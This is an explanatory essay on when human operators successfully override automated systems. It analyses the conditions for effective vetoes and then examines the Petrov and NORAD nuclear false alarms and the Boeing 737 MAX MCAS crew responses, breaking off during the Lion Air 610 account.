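# When people overrule automated systems: documented cases and what made the vetoes work

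## What a veto is and what it needs

A veto, or override, is an operator's act that stops, reverses or refuses to pass on an automated decision. An automated decision is any choice, classification or action that a machine produces and that takes effect unless someone intervenes. The operator is the person whose job is to accept, stop or reverse it, such as a pilot flying with an autopilot or an officer watching a missile-warning screen. More recently, the operator may also be someone supervising an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps.

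Engineers have treated this power as a safety requirement for decades. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, prohibits automated systems from removing the user from command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation sometimes fails. Legislators have followed with the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*, text of July 2026). This requirement has not yet taken effect, because an amendment postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

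A right to intervene does not guarantee a useful intervention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and found that operators caught machine errors in some studies, while in others they accepted wrong outputs or overrode accurate ones.

The operator can approve an action before it happens, interrupt it while it runs, or reverse it afterwards. If the operator does nothing, an action that needs approval waits, while one that can only be interrupted goes ahead even if the machine is wrong. Reversal helps only as far as the action can be undone, which is possible for a wrong bank charge but not for a missile strike.

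Requiring a person to approve every action looks safest but scales worst. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats such approval as inherently impossible for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. The remaining option is monitoring, which needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

### The four outcomes

The machine may be right or wrong, and the operator may accept or override. That gives four combinations, two of which are errors.

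| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Correct acceptance | Harmful veto |
| System is wrong | Missed veto | Correct veto |

A veto counts as missed only if the operator could have stopped the decision. A harmful veto can cause anything from a minute's delay to an aircraft crash. In both cases, "right" and "wrong" refer to the machine's decision, judged by facts established later, so an operator who overrides on a bad hunch can still make a correct veto. A single case is therefore weak evidence of an operator's judgement.

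A high number of vetoes does not show that oversight is good. An operator who blocks everything stops every wrong decision but makes the machine useless. People also override systems for reasons unrelated to errors. Sterz and colleagues note that workers in badly designed oversight jobs may overwrite outputs to feel needed. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual.

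In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In its strictest form, their standard requires operators to intervene when an output is wrong and leave sound outputs alone, so the risks they introduce by intervening count against them.

### Five conditions

Many rights to override an automated system are nominal vetoes, which exist on paper but can hardly be used. Whether people can use a veto in practice depends on time, independent information, authority, a working control and incentives.

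Time comes first because its limit is arithmetical. The time budget T runs from the first sign of a wrong decision to the moment when nobody can prevent its harm any longer. A veto succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

where the last term includes the time the machine itself takes to stop. The FAA chapter divides fault management in much the same way, into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. It also gives a feel for the first term: someone watching a single critical function can respond to a malfunction within a second, and someone busy with another task needs several.

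It can take an operator many minutes to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation hasn't had that time and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge concluded that a person can handle the shutdown if the process tolerates several minutes of thought, but a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process.

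The same inequality applies to desk work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which comes to less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

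Independent information is evidence about the situation that does not come from the system being judged. A doctor who sees only a risk score and the software's explanation of it can check that the two agree, but not whether either is right. The FAA chapter describes a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft from two kinds of radar. A false prediction may come from either radar or from the algorithm that combines them, and the user needs some way to tell which, such as access to the raw data or a separate check. Automatic controllers can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge described, so that no trend is visible until the fault is beyond control.

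Legal texts set a weaker requirement. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of privacy regulators, wants the overseer to have all information relevant to the decision, but that information may all come through the system being overseen. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output but, as Sterz and colleagues point out, does not mention its input. The order in which overseers see information also matters. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score first will tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the system's output only after the person has formed a view.

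Authority is the recognised right to veto without first getting permission. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who must first call a supervisor has no veto if the call takes two minutes and there is only one minute to act, even if the supervisor would readily have agreed.

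A working control is a switch, command or procedure that stops the system when used. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only appears to work a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. An option that is costly, such as halting a whole production line, is still real. Stopping must also leave things safe. A conveyor can simply halt, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised, so the control there amounts to a manual takeover and works only as well as the person who takes over. The FAA chapter adds that a machine should not be able to block the user's actions without a way to override it, unless the user has too little time to decide.

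Incentives are the rewards and penalties for vetoing or staying quiet. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward fast acceptance of AI outputs. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that an operator who must file a report after each override, and who expects to have no good explanation, may let a doubtful output pass. They note that accountability can equally make people more attentive.

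Several guides treat incentives as part of authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines authority as being able to override a system without harming one's career. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise combines the power to act with freedom from repercussions. It is better to keep the two separate, because a person can have full authority to stop a system and still be penalized for doing so. The remedy in that case is a different appraisal scheme, since a clearer job description would not help.

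### How the five compare with the four requirements of Sterz and colleagues

Sterz and colleagues identify four things anyone needs to avert a risk. Causal power is the ability to do something that makes a relevant difference. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. Self-control is the ability to choose a course and carry it through, and fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

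The two lists partly overlap. A working control and authority both contribute to causal power. Independent information contributes to epistemic access, although Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge, which need not come from outside the system. Incentives affect intentions. Time is not a separate requirement, but it affects both knowledge and causal power. An operator with a few seconds' warning can't learn enough to decide, and one who can override the system only for a split second has no causal power.

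The five conditions leave out self-control. An operator who has not slept, or whose mind has wandered during a dull shift, may have all five and still miss the fault, so fatigue and boredom need separate attention in any case where they appear. The five conditions are easier to check than intentions, which leave fewer traces, because an investigator can time an event, test a switch or read a rulebook. Neither list is an experimental result. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that linking particular workplace factors to their requirements will take considerable empirical research.

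Some experimental evidence supports the link to responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. People with a nominal veto seem to sense that it is nominal, even if their organisation formally designates them as the safeguard.

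### Automation bias, alert fatigue and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, despite other available evidence. Controlled experiments have measured it, and it need not come from laziness. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn to other work, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. A system's reliability thus makes people less likely to catch its rare failures. The FAA chapter also warns that constant high reliability may lead users to monitor less vigilantly.

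Alert fatigue has the opposite origin. People pay less attention to warnings or requests after many that needed no action, and this can affect approval prompts (requests that a person permit an action before the system takes it) as much as alarms. According to the FAA chapter, users tend to ignore, mistrust or switch off an alarm that is seldom true. Researchers have often found that false alarms damage performance and trust more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cautions that most of those studies used difficult detection tasks. An earlier experiment with easy misses and easy false alarms found similar effects on trust.

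Bainbridge explained why better machines do not remove these problems. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for failures and taking over when they happen. People are poorly suited to both tasks. Vigilance research had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The FAA chapter limits pure monitoring to 20 minutes. Bainbridge remarked that making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

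Taking over is harder still, because manual skill decays without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months only monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, which they can no longer do once it is automated. Yet they usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

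Asking a person to check the computer also poses a logical problem, because managers install it to decide faster and on more dimensions than a person can. The operator cannot follow each step in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's job impossible where human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place.

Her paper, which predates modern AI, draws on earlier studies to make an argument about process plants. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies persisted. The proposed remedies are partial: short periods of manual control, simulator practice, and training on known errors. None of them can make up for a bad machine, and the Global Privacy Assembly's resolution makes the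 same point about AI systems that are poorly designed or misapplied.

### When to veto, and how often a veto will be wrong

Suppose the operator has a working veto and a doubt. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, L the loss from letting a wrong action through, and B the loss from blocking a right one. Accepting costs pL on average. Vetoing costs (1 − p)B. The veto is the cheaper choice when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

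$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

When B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%, so an operator should stop the machine even when it is 98% likely to be right. Most such vetoes will prove needless.

The formula assumes that the veto prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction q, L becomes qL. With a switch that doesn't work, q is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. The formula also omits the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often best if there is time.

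Incentives change B and L as the operator experiences them. If an employer blames the operator as heavily for needless stops as for harm let through, both losses become 1 for the operator, and the threshold rises from 1% to 50%. The machine's reliability and the public's potential loss have not changed, but a careful, self-interested operator will now let through actions that should be stopped.

A low threshold for vetoing is harder to accept when errors are rare, because the reviewer can block many more good actions than bad ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of 100,000 actions is bad, and the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. The reviewer would then block 80 bad actions and 1,998 good ones.

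| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good actions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

Of 2,078 vetoes, 80 are correct, or about 4%. The reviewer is fairly good at the task, and the share is low almost entirely because bad actions are rare. The FAA chapter similarly explains that when an event is improbable, even a very sensitive warning system will raise mostly false alarms. Catching every bad action would raise the share of correct vetoes only to about 5%, while cutting the rate of wrongful blocks from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 29%.

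This reviewer is worth having only if a bad action does more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless block. At L = 99 and B = 1, the 80 correct vetoes prevent 7,920 units of loss and the 1,998 harmful ones cause 1,998, a clear gain. At L = 10, the correct vetoes prevent only 800 units and the harmful ones still cause 1,998, so the organisation would do better with no reviewer. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the reviewer.

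### How to read a case

Most of what people believe about vetoes comes from single stories, and each story depends on a claim about something that did not happen. Saying that an operator averted a disaster implies that the machine's decision was wrong, that harm would have followed, and that nobody else would have stopped it. The last claim is usually the weakest. Even in the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, we don't know what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on. Missed vetoes need similar scrutiny, to establish whether stopping the machine at that moment would have helped or whether the time to act had already run out.

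Hindsight distorts how people judge the operator. Once they know the outcome, they notice the one reading that pointed to it and overlook the many that pointed elsewhere. A fair judgement considers only what the display showed at the time and how often similar readings had been false alarms.

How far to trust an account also depends on who gives it. An operator may remember being more certain than they were, a manufacturer has reason to blame the crew, and an employer may prefer to blame human error rather than a faulty procedure. Recordings and logs made during the event deserve more weight than interviews given years later, and an account deserves more weight when it reflects badly on whoever gives it.

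The recorded cases are also a skewed sample. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because some types of error may be reported more readily than others. Vetoes are especially prone to this problem because a successful one prevents the accident that would have been investigated. In the example above, the 20 missed vetoes might each lead to an inquiry. The 1,998 harmful ones would mostly appear as delays, if anyone logged them. The 80 correct ones would leave no accident to investigate, so a historian working only from accident files would conclude that this reviewer had never stopped anything.

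## False nuclear warnings that officers rejected

A successful veto usually leaves little trace, but false nuclear warnings frightened governments into investigating. The American files include memos written within hours, a Senate report and a government audit. There is much less Soviet evidence, and the nuclear forces specialist Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls documents on Soviet accidents virtually nonexistent. Most of what is known about the best-known Soviet case comes from interviews that the officer at its centre gave many years later.

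### The night of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from satellites monitoring American missile fields. He was covering for a sick colleague, according to the London think tank Chatham House. The satellites, known as Oko ("eye"), carried infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and a computer determined whether a signal counted as a launch. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Petrov was proud to work on it, and in a 2016 interview for WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he described the posting as beyond his wildest dreams.

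The alarm went off shortly after midnight. The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999) describes a red pulsating button and the word "Start" flashing on the panel. The computer had registered one missile launched from the United States. Over the next few minutes it registered four more, and the warning changed to "missile attack". According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov's post, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

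His crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports more than 30 computer checks, all of which confirmed the attack. The tests and checks could show that the computer was running normally, but they provided no independent evidence of an attack. The fault lay in how the software handled an unusual signal.

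Petrov had little evidence beyond the computer's warning. Operators could look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and in Podvig's account it did not confirm the launches. Chatham House says instead that poor weather prevented a visual check. The difference matters because a picture without missiles is evidence against an attack only if it was clear enough to show them. Chatham House also says that Petrov consulted other Oko satellites and found that they agreed with the warning. That is hard to reconcile with *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), which says that the satellites took turns and that Cosmos 1382 was on watch that night.

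Ground radars would have provided the best check, but they could detect warheads only above the horizon. They gave about 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so real missiles would have appeared on radar roughly 15 minutes after launch. Petrov had less than ten minutes to decide according to the South China Morning Post, and between eight and 15 according to Chatham House, so he probably had to answer before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

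Petrov had several reasons to disbelieve the computer. His training had taught him to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles could do little damage. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even in a tense year. He knew the system because he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The warning carried the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the system could reach that rating in those conditions.

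Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Under the veto threshold, rejecting the alarm at those odds is justified only if wrongly confirming an attack would do more harm than wrongly dismissing one. However, his memory is an unreliable guide to his state of mind. The Sun Journal quotes him as saying "I was not sweating", while the South China Morning Post describes him as "drenched in sweat".

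Accounts also differ on what Petrov did next. According to Podvig, he told the early-warning army's command centre that the alarm was false. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that he refused to pass the alert on. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. However, they think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's account suggests that the staff were calling him for more information. If so, he could not have withheld the alarm, and could only say it was false and leave others to act on his judgement.

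Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues worked out that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were lined up at the time, so high clouds could have reflected light into the satellite's sensors. They call this a guess, but it fits the official commission's reported finding that the software mishandled a signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in a different orbit to see the American fields from a second angle.

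The commission, which reported to the minister of defence, did little to help Petrov. He believed its investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat rather than admit that the hardware was flawed. In 2004 he said that nobody had decorated him because someone would then have had to take the blame, above all the designers, who had received billions in funding. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s, and he ended up living on a small pension in a town outside Moscow. He recalled that nobody would have criticised him for reporting an attack, so his incentives favoured agreeing with the machine.

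### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Since 2022, Podvig has disputed the popular assumptions that the alarm stopped at Petrov's desk and that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on a warning alone. In his reconstruction, the alarm apparently travelled automatically through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff. That put at least three levels of assessment above Petrov, and alarms reached the top fairly regularly.

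If the General Staff had believed this warning, its duty officer would have set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, but if the leaders on the call agreed, they could send a preliminary command that opened the channels for transmitting one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to retaliate.

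Soviet planners had practical reasons to wait. They had no radars close to the United States. Satellites could independently confirm an attack but, in Podvig's view, could not give the leadership more time to decide, which made launching on warning extremely risky. They planned instead to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. One Soviet document suggests the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive but thought these could still destroy 80 targets.

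Other Soviet false alarms suggest that disobeying a faulty machine was less exceptional than Petrov's fame implies. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a false warning of a missile attack from China, which the early-warning army cancelled about seven minutes before the projected impact. Nobody started the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the rocket forces an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, but the others recognised the error and ignored the order.

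The argument against the legend also has gaps. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the 1983 alarm, but this proves little because the Soviet state was secretive and few documents are available. He also notes that the threshold for a preliminary command was not prohibitively high, and that the Soviet Union had begun preparing to launch while an attack was still under way. It was also lucky that the false attack was small. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. A false attack of that size would also have deprived Petrov of his best argument, which was that the attack was too small to be real.

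Petrov could not know how the officers above him would act. The system's designers were especially proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, and he had to tell his superiors, within minutes and without proof, that the computer was wrong. That took courage, and he was right. His report helped the higher command posts reach the correct assessment, but they would probably have reached it without him. Even if they had not, several more steps would have remained before a launch.

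### False attacks on American screens

The United States' missile warning system relied on two different physical signals. Infrared satellites detected a missile's burning motor, and radars then tracked the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe this pairing in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data from all the sensors and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

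Officers at the four posts discussed doubtful signals in conference calls, and more senior people joined as the apparent threat grew. Hart and Goldwater's figures show that the calls rarely reached those senior people.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
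| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

One of the four threat assessments came on 3 October 1979, when one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon duty officer should, under the rules, have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary at that point. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and no missile landed at the predicted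 time. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, the screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. It looked convincing because the data came from software written to simulate an attack, and had somehow entered the live warning system. A threat assessment conference convened immediately, and Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

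Officers then looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither showed an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that it took NORAD eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way. NORAD's briefers later assured Senator Hart that its officers had thought a false warning very likely almost from the start. The briefers had an obvious interest in saying so, and the launch of aircraft suggests that others were less sure.

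The warnings of June 1980 were less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. The SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display also showed an attack from submarines.

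Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

Yet the alert continued to grow. The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater explain as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post also took off as part of the procedure, after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. The whole episode lasted just over half an hour, according to declassified chronologies.

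Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly transmitted messages to show that its lines were open. These had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were transmitting, so they assured the other command posts that all was clear while their equipment was sending out warnings of an attack.

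The false warning recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and bomber crews again started their engines. GAO's audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), lists this alarm among the threat assessment conferences. But a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm stayed below that level, and the memo is probably the better evidence.

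Sources disagree on the date of one false warning from these months. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to 9 November 1979, but Forden says that day's alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better. The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that wrote 2s, although 250 does not. If the call came in June, Brzezinski apparently still believed in the attack after the command posts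 had stopped believing in it, which suggests that the officers' doubts reached him more slowly than the missile count did.

Before the November 1979 failure, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of funds. After the failure, it got a $16 million off-site test facility. After the June 1980 failures, NORAD replaced the imitation warnings with ordinary test messages, added software to check that each outgoing message matched its input, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of attack. Its new rules required the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors. GAO judged the failures of 1979 and 1980 preventable. In 1985, it found that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its false reports, but that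 false reports were still occurring.

### Why the officers could say no

In each case the officers had evidence that bypassed at least part of the fault. In 1980 the error arose in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages, so the sensor data that reached SAC directly were unaffected. In 1979 the error was inside NORAD's computers, and the raw satellite and radar data were also unaffected. Petrov's evidence was less independent because his picture came from the same satellite as the alarm. It could expose a software mistake but not necessarily an error caused by what the sensor had received. The Soviets responded by adding a second viewing angle, which addressed that weakness. A second display is useful only if its data don't pass through the part that failed, and an operator can't always know which part that is.

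Having time to check the warning mattered just as much. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which is long enough to make a phone call, look at the raw data and get a second opinion. A submarine-launched missile can arrive much sooner, and Patriot air defence crews may have only seconds to decide.

Levels of review helped when they brought in different information. SAC could call NORAD, and differences between their screens were a sign of a fault. A chain of officers who all saw the same corrupted number would have added little except delay. Reviewers' duties can also make them more inclined to act. SAC's job included getting its bombers off the ground before missiles arrived, and it sent crews to their aircraft on 6 June even though NORAD was known to be looking for a fault that produced false attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people who judge whether an attack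 is happening should remain separate from those who respond to it.

The most important protection for both countries was that nothing irreversible happened unless someone ordered it. An unsure officer did not have to prove a warning false, because a launch required several people to agree that it was true. Waiting also produced evidence, as on 3 October 1979, when the predicted impact time passed without an impact and helped show that the warning was false. Soviet procedure also relied on waiting for evidence, on a much larger scale.

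Waiting is a safe default only if a country's forces can survive a first strike. Dismissing a real attack for ten minutes would then be terrible, but the country could still retaliate. If leaders believe that they must use their missiles or lose them, every minute of checking seems dangerous. Odom recognised this problem after the June alarms and, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged programmes that would let the United States ride out a large attack and respond when it chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". The default can also change. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has included reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, although Podvig doubts that this makes launch on warning its preferred option.

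During the false alarms, American forces started bomber engines, launched fighters and put command aircraft in the air. These steps were all reversible, and Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's bomber alert as prudent. But an adversary might read them as preparations for war. After the 1979 alarm the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official would not rule it out.

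### What three survivals cannot prove

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told President Carter in June 1980 that "human safeguards" ensured there was no chance of irretrievable action. The peaceful outcomes of these false alarms cannot support that claim. Even if each alarm had an intolerable one in ten chance of ending in war, three in a row would still end peacefully 73% of the time, and eight in a row 43% of the time. People can also study these cases only because they survived them, which is an extreme form of the selection that affects all case histories. The launch procedures are better evidence of safety than the outcomes, because they show how many more things had to go wrong before a launch.

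The cases provide even less evidence about how good the officers' judgement was. No attack was under way in any of them, so someone who dismissed every warning without looking would have had the same perfect record. We would need to see how the officers responded to both real and false warnings to know whether they could tell them apart. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. The confusion they found after the June alarm did not reassure them.

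Circumstances also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the American alarms could have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time, or if relations had been more tense. In March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed as if it might land in the United States. If those launches had coincided with the simulated attack of November 1979, the satellites would have detected real missiles, and the check that exposed the false alarm would have appeared to confirm the attack.

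## The same aircraft fault met by different crews

The nuclear alarms don't show whether another officer would have judged worse, because no two officers faced quite the same fault. Aviation allows a fairer comparison. Aircraft of one type run the same software, recorders log what the machine and the pilots did each second, and occasionally two crews meet the same failure. If one crew lands and the other crashes, something that differed between the flights must explain it, so matched cases like these are better evidence about causes than single cases.

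The closest match is a Boeing 737 MAX that two Lion Air crews flew on consecutive flights with the same faulty sensor. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew met a very similar fault in another 737 MAX. Authority and incentives barely varied, since no pilot needed permission to switch anything off and all of them had their own lives at stake. The flights differed in how much time the crews had, what they knew, how they divided the work, and what happened when they used the controls.

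### How MCAS pushed the nose down

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to improve its handling at high angles of attack. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that determines whether the aircraft tends to pitch up or down when nobody touches the controls. Adjusting the stabilizer is called trimming.

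The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains how a single bad sensor could set off MCAS. The system could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but each of its two flight control computers read only the sensor on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight.

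Once triggered, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. That reset MCAS, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The designers assumed that pilots would bring the aircraft fully back into trim each time. If pilots reversed only part of the trim, the remaining nose-down trim accumulated with every cycle.

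Pilots naturally pull back on the control column when the nose drops. On earlier 737s, this interrupted any nose-down trim from the motor, but it did not stop MCAS. MCAS had to work even while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the interruption when MCAS was active.

The remaining control was a pair of cut-out switches beside the thrust levers. They removed power from the trim motor, which stopped MCAS but disabled the pilots' electric trim switches. The crew could then move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand.

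### Three crews

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the aircraft's left sensor after several days of missing airspeed and altitude readings. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error. The aircraft left for Jakarta that night as Lion Air flight 043. The stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started during takeoff and ran for about 96 minutes, until landing.

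The captain had talked with the engineer and mentioned the new sensor in his briefing. When the airspeed displays disagreed, he compared his own with the first officer's, concluded that his was wrong, and gave the first officer control. He checked the standby instrument only after that, and it confirmed his conclusion. The handover let the pilot with good instruments fly and left the captain free to think about the fault. A third pilot, an off-duty first officer in the cockpit's spare seat, told him that the aircraft was diving.

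The captain noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After three such movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated this as a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which pilots memorise a drill, and used the cut-out switches. He had never read about MCAS, because neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned it, but he recognised the fault from the stabilizer's movements. According to KNKT's preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the first officer trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

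The same aircraft left Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again at take-off. This time the captain, whose instruments showed the false readings, flew while the first officer handled the radio and checklists. Less than two minutes later the captain told the first officer to take control. The first officer answered "standby", and the captain kept flying for more than eight minutes.

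MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive for a while, and then retracted them. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. Each of these vetoes was correct, but none removed the cause. The first officer needed more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and he worked through it while controllers kept issuing new headings. KNKT concluded that the crew never identified the runaway stabilizer.

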